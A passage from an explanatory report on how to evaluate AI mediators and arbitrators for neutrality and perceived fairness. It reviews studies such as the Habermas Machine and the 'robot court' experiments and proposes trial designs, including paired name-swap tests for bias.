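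The team also had a model write the users' replies and reported that mediation made the conversations less toxic. The published results give scores for six mediating models but none for the same threads without mediation, so readers can't check the size of the reduction. A comparison with human-written interventions found that the models wrote longer and less readable messages, asked fewer questions and addressed people as "you" less often. These differences of style don't show whether a message takes sides.

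All three studies share a weakness. A model that tends to settle disputes by splitting the difference will propose a split as mediator, accept it as a party and approve it as grader. Using models from different developers for each role would help, but models trained on similar text may share the same tendency. It is safer to have people check a random sample of conversations, including some from the highest-scoring system, and to have a person play at least one of the parties.

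### Earlier work and the Habermas Machine

An early comparison, Tan and colleagues' *Robots in the Middle* (2024), gave a GPT-4 model and human participants 50 written disputes and had each choose a type of intervention and write a message. Evaluators who didn't know the source rated the model's choice at least as good as the human's in 62% of cases and its message at least as good in 84%. Losey, in *Can AI Replace Human Mediators?*, reports that the model matched or exceeded people in clarity and neutrality. However, the people were not experienced mediators, and nobody replied to the messages, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model would stay neutral over a whole mediation.

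The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, mediates political disagreements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In each group, about five people privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statements. The participants then vote, criticise the statement they chose and receive revised versions.

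To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each to mediate. The mediator earned a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. As in the jersey experiment, the human mediators were not professionals.

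The researchers also tested whether the machine ignored minorities, using a method that could be adapted to disputes. Software placed each opinion and group statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing. If the majority sits at 0 and the minority at 100, a statement at 29 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. On average, minorities made up 29% of the members of divided groups, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The measure is imprecise, because the positions calculated from people's texts correlated with their stated views at only 0.64.

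Participants' own views shifted less evenly. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%, so more people moved towards the majority even though the revised statements gave the minority extra weight. Reading one another's opinions alone did not bring groups closer together. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused the shift, and a better argument may simply have persuaded some people. To assess a mediator's neutrality, an evaluator therefore has to examine both the text and who changes their mind after reading it.

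*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which one person in a political argument could use, change or ignore messages suggested by an AI assistant. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither side's policy views changed.

The Habermas Machine's election would do little to help the builder and the owner settle. With two voters, the vote ties whenever they prefer different proposals. The machine could discard proposals that both consider worse, such as paying lawyers, but it would need another rule to choose between €9,000 and €11,000. Its participants also had nothing to lose by endorsing a statement, whereas each euro in a settlement comes from one of the parties.

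A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), describes how the machine could become unfair. The model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for someone who writes non-standard English, and that person's vote would then count for less. The paper proposes letting participants see and correct the predictions. An AI mediator in a dispute could similarly tell the owner in private what it predicts she wants and ask whether that is right.

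*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the critic Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with genuine deliberation. The objection applies even more strongly to a legal dispute, where one party may simply be right. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further than its predecessor by having AI representatives deliberate for people, who would otherwise spend so much time reading and replying. This would save effort in mediation, but it would be hard to call the settlement the parties' own choice unless they could still reject it.

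### Mediation with real disputants

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial in which an AI mediated between people with a real dispute. At least one commercial AI mediator exists, Dyspute.ai's Adri, whose second version launched in January 2026. According to LawNext (2026), it suits two-party disputes worth less than $25,000, such as small claims and many employment disputes. Dyspute.ai now sells mainly to mediation providers. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* reports that the company's pilot programmes with these providers were only beginning to produce data from real cases. Courts were waiting for the results because, according to the company's Renee Jackson, they would not be the first to test the product.

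A mediation provider using the product gets a dashboard with information that the parties can't see, including confidential feedback and detailed answers to the opening questions. Staff need some of this to notice when a case has stalled and to step in. But a builder who types his lowest figure into a private chat may think only the software will read it. Under the *Model Standards*, a human mediator would need his consent to share it, so the provider should tell him who can see the chat and get his agreement first. Kim's *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* warned in December 2026 that unvetted AI tools could expose confidential information from mediations, and called for contractual safeguards and review procedures.

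A fair trial would offer people with small claims both kinds of mediation and randomly assign those willing to accept either. Detecting a rise in settlements from 50% to 60% would take about 390 disputes in each group, roughly seven times as many as Hale and Gratch had. Before the mediation, the researchers should privately ask each party what they expect to get if it fails, and later count the settlements that left someone worse off than that. After six months, they should check whether the parties have kept to the terms. They should also ask each party separately whether the mediator pressured them, and compare the answers of claimants and respondents, because an average would hide pressure on only one side.

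## Do parties accept an AI decision as fair?

Psychologists were asking people how fair they found a hearing long before AI could conduct one. Their questions measure perceived fairness, which evaluators keep separate from impartiality because a party can't see bias in a single decision. Suppose an AI arbitrator orders the kitchen owner to pay €9,000, but would have ordered only €6,000 if she had a local surname. She sees only one award, politely worded and with reasons that mention her emails, so she may well think it fair. Evaluators could reveal the bias with a paired test, which runs the same case twice and changes only the name.

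People can also reject a sound decision as unfair. An owner who lost because the worktop was never cracked may insist that the system favours builders. Her opinion still matters, because losing parties are more likely to pay without being taken to court if they accept the award as fair.

### What people want from a hearing

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared two kinds of trial in laboratory experiments. In one, each side chose and presented its own evidence, while in the other the decision-maker ran the investigation. People generally thought the trial was fairer when the parties controlled how their case was presented, even if they lost. Thibaut and Walker attributed this to the influence that a party who controls the evidence has over the result.

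The chance to influence a decision only partly explains why people find a procedure fairer when they have a say. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students could comment on a work target only after the experimenter had fixed it. They still rated the procedure fairer than students who had no say, though less fair than students who spoke beforehand.

The psychologist Tom Tyler groups what people look for into four elements: voice, neutrality, respect and trust in the decision-maker's motives. Researchers turn each element into statements that people rate, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The kitchen owner might rate statements like these.

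| Element | Statement to rate | What her rating can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | I had enough opportunity to explain why I didn't pay. | Whether her explanation affected the award |
| Neutrality | The arbitrator treated both of us the same way. | Whether another surname would have changed the result |
| Respect | The arbitrator was polite and took my concerns seriously. | Whether anyone opened her photographs |
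| Trust | The arbitrator was trying to reach the right result. | Whether the result was right |

The statements about respect and trust are poorly suited to software. A language model can easily produce polite text, so its politeness is weak evidence of respect. When a model drafts the award and a human signs it, it's also unclear whose motives the owner is rating. A questionnaire for a system like the AAA's should include separate questions about the AI, the human arbitrator and the institution.

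Many surveys measure only attitudes toward AI in general. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) had people rate three statements, including "Recommendations made by AI systems are generally fair", from 1 to 5. The average was 2.92, just below the midpoint. But a statement that the benefits of using AI in legal mediation outweigh the risks averaged 3.28. People may be willing to use a system without considering it especially fair.

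### Comparing losers with losers

An appellant's impression of a tribunal is "inevitably linked to the outcome of their case", according to the Administrative Justice Council (AJC, 2026). Its working group on digital tribunals consulted advisers and representatives rather than appellants. This keeps appellants' outcomes from influencing their answers, but it also leaves out their views. An evaluator can instead ask all parties and compare winners with other winners and losers with other losers.

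An AI can appear fairer than human arbitrators in a survey if fewer of the people who lost respond. Suppose 90% of winners and 40% of losers call the procedure fair, whether a human or an AI decides. If 50 winners and 50 losers answer a survey about human arbitrators, 65% of respondents call the procedure fair. If 80 winners and 40 losers answer a survey about the AI, because many losers didn't respond, the figure is 73%. The AI appears to have an advantage of eight percentage points, although each group rates the two equally. British Columbia's tribunal doesn't separate winners from losers in its survey summaries.

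Money claims complicate the comparison because many end in a partial win. If the builder claims €12,000 and gets €9,000, he may feel that he won or lost, depending on what he expected. The evaluator should ask both parties what they expect before the award. The evaluator should also report builders' and owners' responses separately, because combined results could hide owners' resentment if the builders were delighted.

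### The robot court

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), the best-known experiment on AI judges, covers only people who lose their cases. A sample of 1,710 Americans, matched to the US population by age, gender, race and politics, each read one short story about a man named John Smith. In one story, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudged lens, and the seller's terms send the dispute to arbitration. In another, he asks for bail on a drug charge, and in a third, he hopes for a short sentence for manslaughter.

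The researchers randomly varied three features of the story: whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was understandable. In an algorithmic hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The standard for an understandable decision was demanding, because the decision-maker had to follow a flowchart that let anyone work out how much each factor counted and what would have changed the result. The stories described both humans and algorithms as highly competent.

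Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. A second experiment repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. These are the average effects of each feature on the fairness rating.

| Change in the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision instead of an opaque one | +0.31 | +0.30 |

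The preference for humans is real but moderate. In the second experiment, the 95% interval for the gap in ratings is about 0.48 to 0.68 points, and the gap is roughly a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who read about the human judge would give the higher rating about 59% of the time, counting each tie as half.

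In the camera arbitration, the story closest to a commercial dispute, the gap between the human and the algorithm was only 0.35, with an interval from almost zero to 0.70. People disliked that procedure whoever ran it, and even the human arbitrator averaged 3.6, lower than the 4.4 for the algorithm in the manslaughter sentencing story. Perhaps Americans distrust arbitration that a seller imposes on its customers, but the stories differ in too many ways for the experiment to show whether that is the reason.

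### How much a hearing makes up for

In the second experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision together raised perceived fairness about as much as using an algorithm lowered it. An algorithm that offered both was therefore rated about as fair as a human who offered neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting".

A hearing and an understandable decision offset the algorithm's disadvantage only when the human judge offered a worse procedure. They helped the human judge at least as much as the algorithm, so when both offered them, the algorithm still trailed by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 points (calculated from the published regressions). The offset is therefore most plausible where AI provides something people wouldn't otherwise get, such as a hearing on a claim for €500.

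It would help the AAA's AI arbitrator much less. That procedure uses only documents, so there is no hearing, and a human arbitrator in an ordinary documents-only case also gives reasons. The owner can read the language model's explanation of why her two changes of plan excused the delay, but she can't use it, as she could a flowchart, to calculate what the award would have been with only one change.

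The researchers also asked why people preferred the human. By their estimate, doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it understood John's perspective less well accounted for 12%, and his opportunity to speak accounted for only 2%. If these estimates are right, much of the gap could close as people see evidence that AI decides accurately.

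These percentages are uncertain, however. Participants rated fairness before they rated accuracy and thoroughness, so someone who had just called the algorithm unfair may have given it lower ratings on the other two to be consistent. The calculation also assumes that no unmeasured attitude, such as a general dislike of computers, affects both the fairness ratings and the others. And the experiments took place in September 2020 and March 2021, before ChatGPT, when a hearing before a computer was harder to imagine.

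### Adding a human reviewer

Most AI systems now in courts and arbitration assist a human. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) extended the robot-court method to this arrangement. In two experiments, 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the human–AI fairness gap, even when the review was minimal.

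The public apparently gives careful and careless human reviewers much the same credit, which should worry the parties because a careful reviewer protects them far better. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that a token reviewer makes a faulty system look legitimate. An institution that measured only acceptance would have no reason to pay for a careful review.

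The reviewer fully closed the gap among White and conservative participants but only partly closed it among Black liberals. In an earlier version of the study, the original gap was also smaller among Black participants, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025). *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a similar pattern in a 2024 American study, in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. An average across the whole public would hide these differences. They may arise because people who expect less from human judges feel they lose less when an AI decides and are less reassured when a human reviews the decision.

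Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people considered AI judges less fair than human judges but rated hybrids about as fair as humans. Their sample of 264 was small for showing that hybrids and humans were rated alike. If they divided it equally into three groups, they had about a 40% chance of missing a gap as large as the robot court's.

According to Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (2026), 58% of participants in the UK agreed that a tribunal process was fair when it used no AI, but only 22% did when AI summarised the bundles of documents. The share who strongly agreed that the process let the judge make an informed decision fell from 33% to 7.5%. These figures don't support the US National Center for State Courts' speculation (NCSC, 2023) that people might readily accept AI for gathering initial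 information because they already use search engines.

The AI summary badly damaged trust, which is odd because a recommendation on the result did no detectable harm in the American experiments. The wording may explain the difference. "The judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation" suggests that the judge did extra work, while "AI summarised the bundle" suggests that the judge didn't read the papers. An experiment could test this by describing the same tool both ways. British and American attitudes may also differ.

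### What an explanation does

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes another experiment on UK adults, by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The 859 participants imagined losing a case that a court had decided with AI's help. Some got an explanation of how the AI worked, some got one of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got none.

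On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 for people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 for those who learned how it reached its recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the robot court study, where accuracy and thoroughness mattered most. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia didn't ask about respect, so their analysis couldn't show whether it mattered. Also, one analysis is about why people prefer a human to an algorithm, while the other is about why an explanation makes people trust an AI-assisted court. An institution could need both a good accuracy record and a considerate explanation.

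The fall in the intention to appeal is harder to interpret. It is welcome if the decision was right, but if the AI had misread the contract, the same explanation would have discouraged people from making an appeal they needed. The press release doesn't mention any comparison between sound and faulty decisions.

### When the loss is real

Participants in these experiments judged stories and had nothing of their own at stake. Readers of John's story knew only the facts the researchers included. The kitchen owner knows which email the AI overlooked, has thousands of euros at stake and would probably welcome a reason to reject the award. She might therefore judge the AI more harshly than a bystander would. But she might also find it less humiliating to lose a case decided by a machine than one decided by a person who seemed to disbelieve her.

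Experiments with money suggest that people behave differently when a decision affects them. In *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*, Whitehead reports a game in which a partner offered participants 10 cents and kept 90. Participants accepted this split more readily from an AI than from a human. A refusal in such games normally leaves both sides with nothing, so people use it to punish a greedy partner, but they get little satisfaction from punishing software.

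The AI in that game was the other party, and the sums were tiny. The result still shows why an evaluator shouldn't assume that people who accept a decision think it's fair. Someone can take 10 cents and still consider the offer outrageous. Likewise, an owner may think an AI's award is unfair but pay it because arguing with a machine seems pointless.

In a laboratory game closer to judging, players broke a rule and received a penalty. They considered penalties from humans and algorithms about equally fair, except that they gave humans extra credit for choosing a lenient penalty. If that holds for real disputes, people may prefer human judges partly because they hope for mercy, which a losing party in a contract claim has less reason to expect.

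Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of how real litigants judge AI and human decision-makers. Sargeant's review for the Nuffield Foundation, *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), found public evaluations for only seven of 45 AI tools used or in development for civil justice in England and Wales. She also reports that no UK study specific to justice has measured how AI-assisted processes affect individuals, so the participants behind the 58% and 22% figures were probably not real parties. She calls for research in real settings instead of more stories.

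### What arbitration professionals say

Professionals are easier to survey than parties. In September 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and Jus Mundi, a legal research company that sells AI tools, published a survey of arbitration professionals. The AAA's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that those who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't.

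Both sponsors have a commercial interest in that headline. The AAA sells an AI arbitrator, and in *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future* it promotes its chief executive Bridget McCormack's argument that AI can show its work in ways that human decision-makers can't. In the AAA's own procedure, however, the parties don't see the AI's legal analysis before the award. The result may still be true, but "grows with experience" is a causal claim, which a single survey can't establish.

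Suppose half of a group of arbitrators rate their trust in AI at 5 out of 7, the other half rate it at 3, and using AI changes nobody's mind. If 80% of the trusting half and 20% of the sceptical half use it regularly, regular users will average 4.6 and everyone else 3.4. A survey would find a gap of 1.2 points even though using AI had no effect on anyone's trust.

Some evidence suggests that trust comes before use. The Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* cites an earlier survey of arbitrators in which 13% used AI tools and 25% of all respondents expressed some openness to them, so at least 12% were open to AI without using it. Quinn Emanuel report that the AAA hopes use will also build trust, because people can try the Resolution Simulator before they commit a real dispute to it.

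The AAA could test whether the simulator affects trust by offering early access to a randomly chosen half of the firms that ask for it, then surveying both groups three months later. Any difference in trust beyond chance would be due to the access. The Pakistani trial also randomly assigned its judges to an AI assistant.

The researchers should also check whether the added trust is deserved. If users of the simulator come to trust sound drafts more and drafts with planted errors less, they have learned something about the tool. If they trust both more, familiarity has made them worse reviewers. Either way, the finding would apply to professionals who see many cases, whereas a householder may have only one arbitration in her life.

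### A courteous system with a biased result

Critics of perceived fairness object that a polite, fluent system can win acceptance for a bad decision. The Nation (2026) says that efforts to make people feel justice before a robot judge aim only at the feeling. The concern has some basis, since being heard improved Lind's students' opinion of a target that was already fixed. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also warn of long hearings that change nothing and soothing explanations that are untrue, and they mention the older worry about "false consciousness", where people believe an unfair procedure is fair.

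Language models make the problem worse because they can give every loser a patient, personal explanation at almost no cost. When a human arbitrator is tired and curt, the owner at least has a reason to look more closely at the award.

Defenders reply that parties who reject a fair procedure won't comply with its result. Tyler's research links perceived fairness to obeying the law, and Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia warn that the savings from robot judges could come with more disobedience. In a small arbitration, enforcing an unpaid award could cost as much as the cheap procedure saved.

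The reply is a good reason to measure acceptance, but not to treat it as a substitute for impartiality. Much of the evidence also concerns people's general willingness to obey the law, which is often self-reported. Whether a losing party pays a particular award may depend more on whether she has the money.

An experiment could test whether people's acceptance of a decision depends on its quality or only on how courteously it is explained. Participants would argue small disputes for real money before an AI arbitrator, and the researchers would study those who lose. Half would lose because the evidence is against them, and the other half because the award ignores an email that should have won them the case. Within each half, randomly chosen participants would get a courteous, personal explanation and the rest a plain one. The researchers would repay the wronged participants afterwards. The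 acceptance rates below are invented.

| | Plain explanation | Courteous explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | 50% | 65% |
| **Decision that ignores the email** | 46% | 62% |

Here courtesy raises acceptance by 15 or 16 percentage points, while a sound decision raises it by only 3 or 4. An institution with results like these shouldn't cite satisfied parties as evidence that its awards are good. If acceptance instead fell from 60% to 25% when the award ignored the email, the parties' complaints would be a useful warning of a bad award. About 780 losing parties, 195 in each of the four groups, would usually be enough to detect a ten-percentage-point effect of either courtesy or decision quality.

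An institution could test whether perceived fairness affects compliance by asking losing parties in real disputes how fair they found the procedure as soon as they receive the award, then recording who pays on time without a court order. It would need to compare people who owe similar amounts and can afford to pay. If those who called the procedure unfair pay just as often as those who called it fair, the case for seeking the parties' acceptance is weaker than its defenders think.

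Neither test would detect bias based on the parties' names, so the institution should also run a paired test on the same system and publish the flip rate and any directional bias alongside the acceptance figures for losing parties. If acceptance is high but the system does badly on the paired test, losing parties are accepting unequal treatment as fair.
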